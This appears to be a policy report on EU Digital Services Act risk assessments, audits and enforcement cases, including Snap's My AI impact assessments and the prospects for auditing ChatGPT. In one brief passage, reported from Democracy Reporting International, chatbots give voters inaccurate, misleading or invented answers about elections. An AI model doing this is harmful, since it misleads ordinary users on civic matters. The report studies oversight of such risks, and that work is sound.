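A tool can make little difference if few people use it. Suppose 5% of teenagers on an app set a daily limit, and each then spends 20 minutes less a day on it. Average use across all teenagers on the app falls by only one minute a day. If half set a limit with the same effect, the average falls by ten minutes. Readers of the company's report can't tell which case is closer to the truth, although the company can find out.

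TikTok's Daily Screen Time tool lets minors and parents set limits on screen time. In its public risk assessment, TikTok listed the tool as a safeguard for minors without giving evidence that it worked. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents released in US litigation show that TikTok's teams believed time-management tools would do little about harmful use by minors. The assessment therefore seems to have omitted something important that staff knew about the safeguard. This case may not be typical, because lawsuits tend to bring out a company's most embarrassing documents.

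Other companies made even the safeguard hard to identify. Meta wrote that Instagram users can turn to time-management tools, but did not specify which risk the tools address. To learn what the tools are, a reader has to go to another section, follow a link to an outside website, find the heading "support tools" and open another page. In Facebook's 95-page report, the term "problematic use" appears once, as background to a countermeasure.

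X acknowledged that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression, anxiety, social isolation and self-harm. As a countermeasure, it cited its ban on promoting or encouraging suicide and self-harm. That ban may protect some people, but it does not limit how much time they spend on X.

The Coordination Group drew up a list of figures that would let outsiders judge such measures, including:

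- the number of users who have changed a setting from its default
- the distribution of daily time spent on the service, for all users and for those known to be under 18
- the number of people exposed to content related to a systemic risk, and how that number changes with the setting they choose
- how often under-18s see age-inappropriate content, and how often they would see it without the company's filters

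The last item requires an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. Companies can often estimate this because they test new features by giving them to some users and withholding them from others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants assessments to include combined results from these experiments, along with the product teams' goals. It also suggests user surveys, which Snap and Instagram already run.

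All of this would apply to chatbots with little change. A chatbot company could report how many under-18s have memory switched on, how long they talk to the chatbot each day, and how that time changed in a trial group without memory.

### When companies attribute harm to bad users

Companies wrote far more about what users post than about how their own products work. For example, the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that Snap's seven pages on physical and mental well-being dealt mostly with harmful content. Snap failed to consider three central features of Snapchat: disappearing messages, a Quick Add function that can recommend adults to minors, and a map of users' locations. Any of these could encourage excessive use or unwanted contact even if every message followed the rules.

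A company can respond to harm caused by offenders by hiring moderators and removing posts. To reduce harm caused by a ranking system that favours whatever keeps people watching, it may have to change the ranking and accept that people watch less. It therefore has a financial reason to prefer blaming offenders, even when the ranking system is also partly responsible.

Outside evidence suggests that design matters. In one test that the Coordination Group describes, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, simulated a 13-year-old girl in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. One in three of the videos YouTube suggested next contained harmful eating disorder content, and nearly three in four were about eating disorders or weight loss. The Center also found that YouTube's crisis-resource panels appeared in only two of the EU's 27 countries. The test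 covered only one simulated user, but it measured behaviour that Google's assessment described only in general terms.

Companies sometimes had such evidence themselves. Twitter's researchers, working with academics, found in 2021 that its algorithm amplified political content compared with a chronological feed. In all seven countries they studied, mainstream right-wing parties benefited at least as much as left-wing ones, and often substantially more. The company, by then called X, cited the study in its risk assessment as evidence that the causal effect of recommender systems is hard to determine. The Coordination Group accepts that one study doesn't settle the matter, but notes that X supplied no further research to support its reading.

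### Whether the second round improved on the first

*From First to Second Iteration* rates five companies as "very weak", "weak", "limited", "strong" or "very strong" on four benchmarks. Meta's rating covers Facebook and Instagram, and Google's covers Search and YouTube.

| Company | Role of the product's design | Breadth of risks to public debate | Whether outsiders can assess the measures | Openness about staff and consultation |
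|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company was rated above "limited" on any criterion, and all five did badly on whether outsiders can assess their measures. The two organisations conclude that the second round was not substantively different from the first. Companies still described elections mainly as a target for disinformation and foreign interference, and paid little attention to how their ranking systems affect which political views people see. Facebook's and Instagram's reports were nearly identical, even though Instagram has a younger audience and more political influencers.

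Some passages were better. LinkedIn considered whether its own design might worsen harm, although it largely concluded that the platform's professional character protects it. X recognised that abuse can make people afraid to speak, and that users may see only some kinds of opinion.

The study gives no comparable scores for the first round, so the finding of little change rests on its authors' judgement. Their earlier analysis didn't include LinkedIn. They also don't state how many people rated each report or how often the raters disagreed. Another reader might have rated some of the "weak" entries "limited", but could hardly have rated them "strong", because the companies disclosed no baseline figures or measured outcomes.

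ECNL found some progress by 2025 but still had five complaints: vague descriptions of risk, too little attention to fundamental rights, irrelevant or missing data, unclear effects of consultation, and neglect of the EU's different countries and languages. These findings are compatible with TikTok's new candour about extended use. The study that found no real change was about elections, not children's well-being, and a company can improve its account of one risk while reusing last year's text on another.

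Companies also reversed some measures after describing them. X had listed its block function as protection against gender-based violence, but in 2024 it let blocked accounts see a user's public posts again. In January 2025, Meta loosened the hateful conduct rules that its assessments had described as protection for women and LGBT users. The Coordination Group asks both companies to explain what assessment led them to decide that the earlier protections were unnecessary.

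### The regulators' own summary

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, with the Commission, to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and of best practices for mitigating them. The first came out in November 2025 and the second on 1 July 2026. For the second, the Board used the published assessments of all 25 services, along with audits, regulators' observations and submissions from 33 outside organisations.

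Neither report identifies any best practices. The Board writes that it is too early to do so, and warns readers not to assume that a common measure works, since companies may have adopted it because it was cheap or easy. For example, it says that the presence of screen-time tools in a report doesn't prove they are effective. The warning is sensible, but the critics had made the same point over a year earlier, and companies still have no official view on which measures are good enough.

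Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, criticises the Board's first report for summarising when it should have evaluated. The paper is dated April 2026 but appeared in July, around the time of the second report. Watolla finds that the Board rarely links a claim to its source, so readers learn that "several" companies reported a risk but not which ones. She also finds no analysis of which risks are the most prominent, although the law requires one.

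She seems mistaken in one objection, that the Board covered only harms that had already happened and ignored foreseeable ones. She quotes the report's statement that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which seems to mean the opposite. The Board's second report makes this clearer by distinguishing the risk of harm from harm that actually occurs.

Her comparison of how companies rate risks is more useful. In their 2024 reports, Snapchat graded severity on three levels, Pinterest on four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google used no scale. Most of the companies rate each risk twice, first without countermeasures (inherent risk) and then with them (residual risk). Meta's ratings for illegal content were as follows (a higher tier is worse):

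| Type of illegal content | Facebook: inherent risk | Facebook: residual risk | Instagram: inherent risk | Instagram: residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Infringement of copyright and similar rights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta rated Facebook's three risks at different levels before accounting for its countermeasures, and rated all three at 2 afterwards. Its countermeasures may be strongest where the danger is greatest, but staff may also have assumed that a risk they were managing belonged near the bottom of the scale. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without the data behind the ratings. Readers also can't compare a "2" from Facebook with a "low" from Pinterest.

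The Board's second report meets some of Watolla's objections. It sorts countermeasures by type of service and cites page numbers from companies' reports for its examples. But the main text still mostly describes what "some providers" mentioned. *From First to Second Iteration*, a response to the first report, warns that companies may take this kind of reticence as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough. In *Elections, health, scams* (2026), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) uses the second report to argue that platforms should now act on disinformation, since they themselves recognise it as a serious risk.

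Political pressure may explain some of the Board's caution. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, notes that the Commission faced deregulatory pressure at home and US government accusations that the DSA amounts to censorship. He reads the first report partly as a rebuttal, because it repeatedly presents the law as protecting free speech.

### Why the reports contain so little data

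According to the Coordination Group, companies have said they don't publish more figures because the data could reveal trade secrets or help people evade safeguards. They also argue that the DSA doesn't explicitly require them to support their claims with additional data.

Platforms have good reason to keep some information confidential. A recommender system gives different weights to a like, a comment and a share, and someone who knew the exact weights could exploit them. The Coordination Group therefore proposes giving auditors the weights and telling the public only which quarter of the range each one falls into. Publishing the share of 15-year-olds who use a bedtime reminder seems much less likely to help a spammer.

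The legal argument is stronger than the Coordination Group allows. Article 35 requires measures to be effective but doesn't set out how to demonstrate it. The Group replies that the DSA aims at trust and that trust needs proof, but that general aim doesn't specify which figures a company should publish. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that the Commission had given no formal guidance on demonstrating effectiveness, and that each company and auditor largely took its own approach. Regulators are therefore partly to blame for the vagueness of the first round of assessments.

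The Commission has since issued detailed guidelines on elections, which came too late for most of the reports published in 2024, and on protecting minors, which it adopted in July 2025. But in March 2026 ECNL was still asking for clear rules on what data companies must disclose. The Board answers that the system is at an early stage and that future reports will benefit from enforcement cases and researchers' new rights to platform data.

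Regulators also receive fuller versions of the assessments than the public does, so the evidence critics find missing may be in the version the Commission reads. If it isn't, the Commission has to request it separately, and *From First to Second Iteration* argues that this defeats the purpose of having companies report. Scott found that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems more than two years into the DSA.

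### How the Commission used Temu's assessment

The European Commission fined the marketplace Temu for failing to conduct a proper risk assessment, calling the failure "a particularly serious infringement". The decision was the first of its kind under the DSA's risk assessment rules.

The investigators read Temu's 2024 assessment and an interim one from 2025, but they also had much more evidence. The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln* lists two formal requests for information, submissions from third parties, and data from customs and market surveillance authorities. In that data, large shares of the products in the tested categories broke the rules. The Commission could therefore compare what Temu had written about illegal products with what officials had found in Temu's parcels.

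The Commission concluded that Temu's 2024 assessment underestimated the danger to consumers and relied too heavily on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from Temu's own site, according to MLex's *Temu fined €200m under digital law in second EU non-compliance decision* (2026). Temu also hadn't assessed whether one of its design features, commissions for influencers whose posts lead to sales, could spread unsafe products further. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Catalina Goanta, who said this was the first time the Commission had recognised influencer marketing as a risk factor for illegal content.

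Temu calls the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*, the company objects that the decision concerns its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems". Those systems may have improved since, but the decision was about whether Temu had assessed its risks properly in 2024.

A chatbot company could make the same mistake by summarising published research on AI and loneliness without examining its own users' conversations. The Commission would recognise the mistake, but would have more trouble proving that the company had underestimated the danger, because no authority inspects chatbot conversations and counts the harmful ones, as customs services do with imported goods.

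### Chatbots inside search engines and social networks

Several services that publish DSA assessments already have a chatbot built in. Bing has Microsoft's Copilot, Google Search uses Gemini models, Facebook and Instagram have Meta AI, Snapchat has My AI, and X has Grok. The passages about these chatbots in the published assessments should be the best available preview of an assessment of ChatGPT.

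The Board's second report doesn't name any of these chatbots. It usually treats AI as a "risk factor", meaning something that makes another risk worse. Most of its examples involve people using generative AI to produce fake reviews, deepfakes, propaganda or sexual images of children and then spreading them on a platform. A user could make this material with another company's tool, and the platform mainly distributes it.

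The Board's extracts from company reports follow a similar pattern. In Instagram's 2025 report, Meta wrote that "GenAI advancements" could affect risks to public security, and elsewhere it listed "nudification tools", which make people in photographs appear naked, among new trends in sexual exploitation. Neither passage is about teenagers' conversations with Meta AI. Google's 2025 report lists the risk of people using generative AI to get written instructions for child abuse or help with grooming and blackmailing minors. This is closer to a chatbot risk because the harm lies in the answer itself, but the quoted sentence doesn't link the risk to Search, Gemini or any other product.

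Microsoft named a risk that content on Bing could reinforce harmful stereotypes. This risk could apply to conversational answers as well as to lists of links, but the two would need different tests, because a search engine may rank prejudiced pages too highly, while a chatbot can generate new prejudiced text.

Some companies say in their published reports that they block forbidden requests typed into a chatbot. Some also conduct red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make an AI system misbehave. The Board gives no results from these exercises. A company could truthfully report that it does red teaming whether its testers succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts or in 400.

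Democracy Reporting International, an outside group, told the Board more specifically that several chatbots had answered basic questions about candidates, parties and voting rules with inaccurate, misleading or invented information. It also said that no chatbot consistently sent users to an official source. The passage the Board quotes contains no error rates, but it does describe how a chatbot can misinform an ordinary voter who isn't trying to misuse it.

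Emotional dependence gets even less attention. The Board's introduction mentions concerns about chatbots and the mental well-being of minors, but its section on physical and mental well-being lists only design features, ways of making money and recommender systems as risk factors. Many of the other sections also list AI systems. The section mentions the one-sided attachments that minors form to influencers, but not attachments to chatbots, which can answer a child by name.

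The Board chose short extracts from 25 reports, so companies may have written more about their chatbots than it quotes. But the assessments mostly describe bad users bringing harmful content to a neutral service. That approach would suit ChatGPT poorly, because OpenAI's model writes the replies and a lonely teenager who talks to it every night is using it much as intended. Google's entry on YouTube and behavioural addiction would be a better template, because it starts with the product's features and describes how they may affect a child. OpenAI could write the same kind of entry about ChatGPT's memory and add the usage figures that Google left out.

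## What the independent audits of those platforms found

Outsiders can't check most of what Meta and TikTok wrote in their risk assessments because the companies kept the data to themselves, but auditors have "privileged access to internal platform data" (Albert 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*) and can check it. Zornetta (2026) counts the audits among the DSA's most significant innovations, since critics had long seen platforms' own transparency reports as public relations. Companies published full rounds of audits in late 2024 and late 2025, and part of a third by 1 December 2026.

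### How auditors reach an opinion

The company chooses and pays its auditor, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audit. A firm that recently advised the company on DSA compliance or tested its content moderation cannot do the audit, but a firm that audits the company's accounts can. The company must give the auditor access to its test environments and staff, and may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

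The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each legal duty with "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance based on sufficient evidence. An auditor who gives a positive conclusion should have looked hard enough to notice a serious breach, but doesn't guarantee there was none.

"Positive" means the company complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or comments on the company's benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a company that sends some notices late can get the same overall result as one that ignored a danger to children.

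The benchmarks matter because many of the DSA's terms are vague. For example, the law requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. An auditor can check whether Facebook met its own deadline, but whether 72 hours is fast enough is a legal question. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. If the company meets those benchmarks but the auditor has doubts about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments".

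For risk assessments, the regulation also requires the auditor to judge whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are effective, partly by comparing how the company dealt with each risk before and after introducing a countermeasure. But the auditor has to test the product itself, including its algorithms, only if the other evidence leaves "reasonable doubts" or the auditor thinks a test is necessary.

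### The results of two rounds

The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The table combines his findings with findings from Holznagel and from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). "Risk duties" are the duties to assess systemic risks (Articles 34(1) and 34(2)) and to reduce them (Article 35(1)).

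| Service | First auditor | First round: risk duties | Second auditor | Second round: overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | FTI Consulting | Negative on 34(2) and 35(1) | BDO | Negative |
| Facebook | EY | No opinion | EY | No opinion |
| Instagram | EY | No opinion | EY | No opinion |
| TikTok | KPMG | No opinion | KPMG | Negative |
| AliExpress | KPMG | No opinion | A different firm | Negative |
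| YouTube | EY | Positive, some possibly with comments | EY | Negative |
| Snapchat | EY | Positive, some possibly with comments | EY | Positive with comments |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | Positive, some possibly with comments | Deloitte | Negative |

The overall opinions look severe. Of the 23 services in the second round, 19 received a negative one. But most of the failures behind them had little to do with risk assessment, as KPMG's figures for individual duties show:

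| Duty | Article | Negative conclusions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 16(5) | 43% |
| Tell users the outcome of their complaints | 20(5) | 24% |
| Give priority to reports from approved expert organisations | 22(1) | 23% |
| Publish the required content moderation data | 15(1) | 22% |
| Take effective measures against systemic risks | 35(1) | 9% |
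| Identify and assess systemic risks | 34(1) | 5% |

Auditors were willing to fail their clients on duties with a fairly clear test, such as whether a platform had told the user about its decision. They seldom found a breach of the risk duties, even though outside readers of the same companies' assessments found large gaps. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found three central features of Snapchat missing from Snap's assessment, yet EY gave Snapchat no negative conclusion on the risk duties in that round.

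Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but KPMG is one of the auditors, and its totals exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor reaches 90 positive and 10 negative conclusions one year, and the next year gives no opinion on five of the ten duties that failed. The negative share would fall from 10% to about 5% even if the company had changed nothing.

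### Why auditors gave no opinion

Four of the first 19 audits, those of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, contained no opinion on the main risk duties. The number in the second round, calculated from KPMG's percentages, was again four, out of 22 or 23 services depending on the duty.

When auditors declined to give a conclusion, their usual reason was that the Commission was already investigating the company. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised its members not to give one in many such cases. EY explained in its Facebook report that the investigation might produce important contrary evidence, so it couldn't be confident in an opinion. Albert suspects that the firms also fear professional or legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

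Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets an auditor skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. He also notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. The firms have somewhat more support than Holznagel allows, because Article 37 provides for cases where an auditor cannot reach an opinion and requires the auditor to explain why. But it is hard to see why the mere possibility of unseen evidence should prevent an opinion, since reasonable assurance already allows for the fact that an auditor never sees everything.

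Under the industry's approach, auditors' opinions are missing where they would be most useful, because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a breach. An investigation can last for years, and Albert warns that appeals could further extend the period without an opinion.

The lack of settled standards, by contrast, mostly led auditors to give mild approval, and 45% of the second-round conclusions on Article 34(1) were "positive with comments". In the comments, auditors tended to ask for better paperwork. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. According to Albert, they did not say that any particular feature should have had one, because they would first have had to decide what counts as a "critical impact".

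### How EY audited YouTube and FTI audited X

EY's first audit of YouTube, which Google (2024) published, covered 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. For Article 34, EY's staff inspected the criteria and thresholds Google used to score the probability and severity of each risk, and its reasons for the scores. They also read documentation and code for the recommender system and confirmed that its main parameters matched Google's public description.

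These checks can show whether Google followed its own procedure and described its system accurately, but not whether the system suggests eating disorder videos to a 13-year-old. A campaign group tested that with a single simulated user. EY had far better access and could have run a larger version of the same test, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned Google's scoring criteria or estimated the risks itself. EY also wrote that it offered no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

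FTI Consulting was stricter with X. It gave its opinion even though the Commission had opened an investigation of X in December 2023. FTI wrote that it had not seen evidence that X had assessed its risks "in a robust and effective way". In particular, X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data risks in a separate document, but didn't provide the document.

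FTI also objected that X listed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI thought X should also have considered the harm that such posts can do while they stay up.

In its first audit implementation report, the document in which a company answers its auditor's recommendations, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry coalition. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation and rated the rest "positive" or "positive with comments", but its overall opinion was still negative because so many investigations were open. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and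 Instagram for the same reason.

The DSA lets companies change auditors, and X may have had other reasons for leaving FTI, but the switch is what one would expect if companies can shop for a convenient opinion. Random assignment of auditors addressed that problem in Gujarat. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed firms.

Albert describes FTI's objections as procedural, so even this audit provides little evidence of whether X harmed anyone. X could have resolved many of the objections by writing a fuller document, without changing its ranking system.

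### When companies acted on an audit

Other companies responded better, at least on narrower points. *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* (Broughton Micova, 2024) gives two examples. LinkedIn's auditor found that the company gave users too little information about decisions on reported content and unduly restricted their ability to complain. LinkedIn promised in its implementation report to fix both problems by early 2025. Meta's auditor found that the company's transparency reports lacked measures of accuracy, and reported that Meta had corrected this by the time of publication.

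Both companies changed something after an auditor identified a specific failure, so these audits pass the second test of effectiveness, at least for complaints and reporting. Broughton Micova infers that audits could have the same effect on systemic risks if regulators set more explicit expectations. This seems plausible, but these fixes were cheap, and a company would have more reason to resist if its auditor told it to make its feed less absorbing.

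Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification in its 2026 assessment, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Only a regulator or court can force a company to act on an auditor's findings.

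### What the Commission found at the same companies

KPMG gave no opinion on AliExpress's risk duties in the first round. In July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million for breaching those duties (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to a summary by the documentation centre CDE Almería, the Commission found that AliExpress had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspect products and had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal ones. An auditor with access to staffing records and detection logs could have looked into both. AliExpress has reportedly said that it will appeal and that the fine ignores improvements it has made (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million*, 2026).

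Temu had not published an audit by December 2025, about a year and a half after its designation, so it offers no comparison. But the Commission's methods in the investigation that led to Temu's fine differed sharply from an auditor's usual ones. An independent testing organisation bought products from the site as an ordinary customer would. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and that many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child.

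The Commission was also more specific than the auditors about new features. While auditors were recommending clearer policies on when to assess them, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite Rewards without assessing it first. The programme gave users points for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew it from the EU.

The Commission may eventually agree with FTI, X's auditor, that X breached risk duties. It had not yet decided on those duties when it fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties.

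None of these is a clear case of an auditor approving a risk assessment that the Commission later condemned. That is only weak evidence that the auditors were accurate, because they often declined to judge the duties the Commission was examining.

### Why auditors and the Commission differ

A likely reason is that auditors who follow a company's benchmarks check whether it did what it set out to do, while the Commission checks whether it did what the law requires. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law too, since Article 37 tells them to assess compliance with the DSA itself. But EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". Holznagel gives an example of what such an audit can miss. The DSA requires Facebook to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and campaigners complained that Facebook didn't remember when users had chosen it. EY's report did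 not mention the problem.

Auditors' more limited access is a smaller part of the explanation. The Commission can draw on customs data, third-party evidence and products it has bought, and auditors can't get all of this. But they can see the company's internal systems and question its staff, and they could also buy products such as chargers. In most cases, they lacked a firm instruction to test.

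The client relationship may also matter. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, yet the same firms issued many negative conclusions on notices and complaints. Auditors may be honest but find vague duties hard to judge. Alternatively, clients may tolerate criticism on small matters but not on the risk duties, where a breach can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The published opinions fit both explanations. To tell them apart, someone would have to check a sample of audits independently, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

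The auditors have a fair defence. They had to judge new duties against terms such as "reasonable, proportionate and effective", with no court decisions or earlier audits to guide them. The Commission published its rules on audit method in February 2024, more than five months into the period that EY's YouTube audit covered. Under those rules, auditors had to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. An auditor that set stricter standards of its own could have been accused of exceeding its role, and would have had to defend those standards with reasonable assurance.

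Auditors also have a narrower job than many critics want. They check whether a company complies with the law, and a company can comply and still leave some users unhappy. KPMG itself says that auditors need more guidance on the risk duties. This defence should weaken over time, however. Most companies in the 2026 reports that Scott and Jahangir examined compared themselves with the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, and the decisions on Temu and AliExpress give auditors examples of what the Commission considers inadequate.

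### What an auditor of ChatGPT would face

Many of the duties that auditors judge most confidently, such as complaint handling, apply to online platforms rather than search engines. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so risk assessment will probably make up a larger share of its audit. The guidelines on minors are also written for online platforms. An auditor could still borrow ideas from them, but OpenAI could object that they don't apply.

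The auditor would also need to decide whether the designation covers ordinary conversation or only web search. If it avoids legal interpretation, as EY did with Facebook, it may accept OpenAI's answer. An assessment limited to search could then get a positive opinion without anyone having examined emotional dependence.

An auditor can test ChatGPT by typing messages and reading the replies, which is easier than testing a recommender system with simulated users and viewing histories. But memory makes a chatbot harder to test. A new test account has no history, while a lonely teenager may get replies that draw on months of personal conversations. To reproduce those replies, the auditor would have to build up long artificial histories or read real conversations. The Commission's regulation allows access to personal data, though few people would want an accounting firm to read what they told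 ChatGPT in private.

The regulation also calls for auditors to choose samples that reflect changes to the service, personalisation and the situation of groups such as minors. On YouTube, EY could compare the recommender's main parameters with a published list. A language model has no equivalent list that explains why one user was told to call a friend and another to keep talking, so the auditor would have to rely on repeated test conversations.

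ChatGPT's auditor has little earlier work on chatbots to draw on. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessment added risks about people who use AI when thinking about suicide and about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The auditor can therefore at least ask why OpenAI left out a risk that Google included. But if the Commission opens an investigation into ChatGPT's risk assessment before the audit is finished, an auditor who follows the industry's guidance may give no opinion on the assessment.

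## What regulators found when they read chatbots' risk assessments

Regulators' case files give a closer view than audits of how companies assess their chatbots' risks, because a regulator, unlike an auditor working as a paid contractor, can demand every draft, question executives and threaten to stop the product. The most detailed file is on My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Two newer investigations into Grok on X are unfinished.

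### Snap's five assessments of My AI

Snap, which runs Snapchat, first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released one, called My AI, by the end of February. My AI uses OpenAI's language models, keeps summaries of past conversations so it can use facts about the user later, and appears at the top of the user's chat list. Snap called it an "AI best friend" in an internal document.

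According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap dated its first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) 24 February 2023 and released its chatbot, My AI, three days later to subscribers of Snapchat+, its paid tier. It dated a second version of the DPIA 13 April and opened My AI to all UK users on 19 April. Between the two releases, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily users but about 25.5% of the subscribers who could use it.

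Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but they met on 20 April, the day after the full release. When the ICO asked to see the DPIA, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. On 19 May the ICO formally demanded every version. Snap's third version is dated the same day, and its fourth is dated 26 May, the day Snap handed it over. Snap sent redacted copies of the three older versions and supplied unredacted ones on 5 June.

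On 6 October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It had provisionally concluded that Snap had broken the law, and it proposed to bar Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the company had a compliant DPIA. Snap delivered a fifth version of the DPIA on 22 November, almost nine months after My AI launched. The ICO held a hearing in December and closed the case on 21 May 2024, satisfied with the fifth version. The proposed order never took effect, so My AI stayed available throughout.

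The ICO found four provisional faults in the early versions, one for each thing that a DPIA must contain:

| What a DPIA must contain | Fault in the early versions | What Snap added in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how the company uses personal data | Unclear on how Snap used conversations for advertising, how long it kept data and what sensitive data it handled | A step-by-step account of what Snap sends to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplies the advertisements, with storage periods and user numbers |
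| An assessment of whether that use is necessary and proportionate | Nothing on how generative AI changes what people share | A comparison with older search and query services |
| An assessment of the risks to users | Nothing on advertising to teenagers, on handling sensitive data on a large scale, or on users' poor understanding of a new technology | Seven risks, with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for teenagers based on the fifteen standards of the Children's code |
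| Measures against those risks | No extra measures for teenagers, an unexplained change to a warning, and internal policies that Snap mentioned but didn't describe | Measures for teenagers, a description of security controls, and the alternatives Snap had rejected, with its reasons |

Snap had completed its first DPIA before launch, as the law requires, so a regulator who checked only the dates would have passed it. But the early versions rated each risk with single words such as "probable" or "high" and gave no reasons. Snap said that its detailed analysis was in separate internal documents linked from the DPIAs, so it may have thought about the risks more carefully than the DPIAs suggest.

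One of the seven risks in the fifth version is that teenagers may rely too heavily on My AI for emotional support, "potentially leading to isolation or loneliness". Snap included this risk only after the ICO had threatened to stop the chatbot.

### The high risk that Snap recorded "in error"

In each of the first four versions of its risk assessment, Snap rated the overall risk to 13- to 17-year-olds as "high". It also rated the risk that would remain after its countermeasures as "high", and marked that risk "accepted".

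If a company's DPIA shows that a high risk remains, UK law requires the company to consult the ICO before it starts using the data. Snap hadn't consulted the ICO, which provisionally treated this as another breach.

Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed statement that staff had met between 22 and 24 February 2023, concluded that their measures dealt with all the high risks, and settled on a "medium" rating for children. The executive said the first DPIA recorded this wrongly and the team repeated the mistake in the next three versions without noticing. The ICO found some inconsistency in Snap's explanations and pointed out that the company had made an important error four times in a process it described as "careful, thorough and rigorous". But the ICO accepted that Snap had recorded the rating "in error", so Snap had not had a duty to consult.

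Snap's DPIA did not protect teenagers, whether or not the company's explanation is right. If the explanation is right, staff made the real decision in meetings, and for three months nobody corrected the most important line in the DPIA. In that case, the DPIA had little influence on the launch and was a poor record of what the company thought. If the explanation is wrong, Snap gave teenagers a chatbot that it considered high-risk.

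The case may also discourage companies from being frank. To show why it had started investigating, the ICO quoted the "high" rating in its decision. Another company that wants to avoid an investigation now has a reason to write "medium". The theory of self-assessment predicts this kind of caution. In its fifth version, Snap rated none of the remaining risks as high.

### What changed in the chatbot itself

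The fifth DPIA was far more detailed than the others, but My AI itself changed much less. The ICO's decision describes these measures:

- Snapchat shows people a notice when they first open My AI. The notice used to tell them not to share confidential or sensitive information, but in May 2023 Snap moved this advice to a support page. It revised the notice in December 2023, after the preliminary enforcement notice, and now counts it among the measures that discourage people from sharing such information.
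- Parents can see whether their teenager is using My AI. By February 2024, Snap had also given them a switch to turn it off.
- Snap tells OpenAI whether the user is under 18, so that the chatbot can give answers suitable for the user's age.
- My AI refuses to write school essays.

The revised notice and the parental switch clearly came after the ICO's intervention. The other two are harder to date. The ICO wrote that Snap had identified its measures for teenagers in the fifth DPIA and "subsequently implemented" them. But Snap had already told the ICO in July 2023 that it informed OpenAI when a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. So at least some of the apparent progress came from Snap describing an existing safeguard better.

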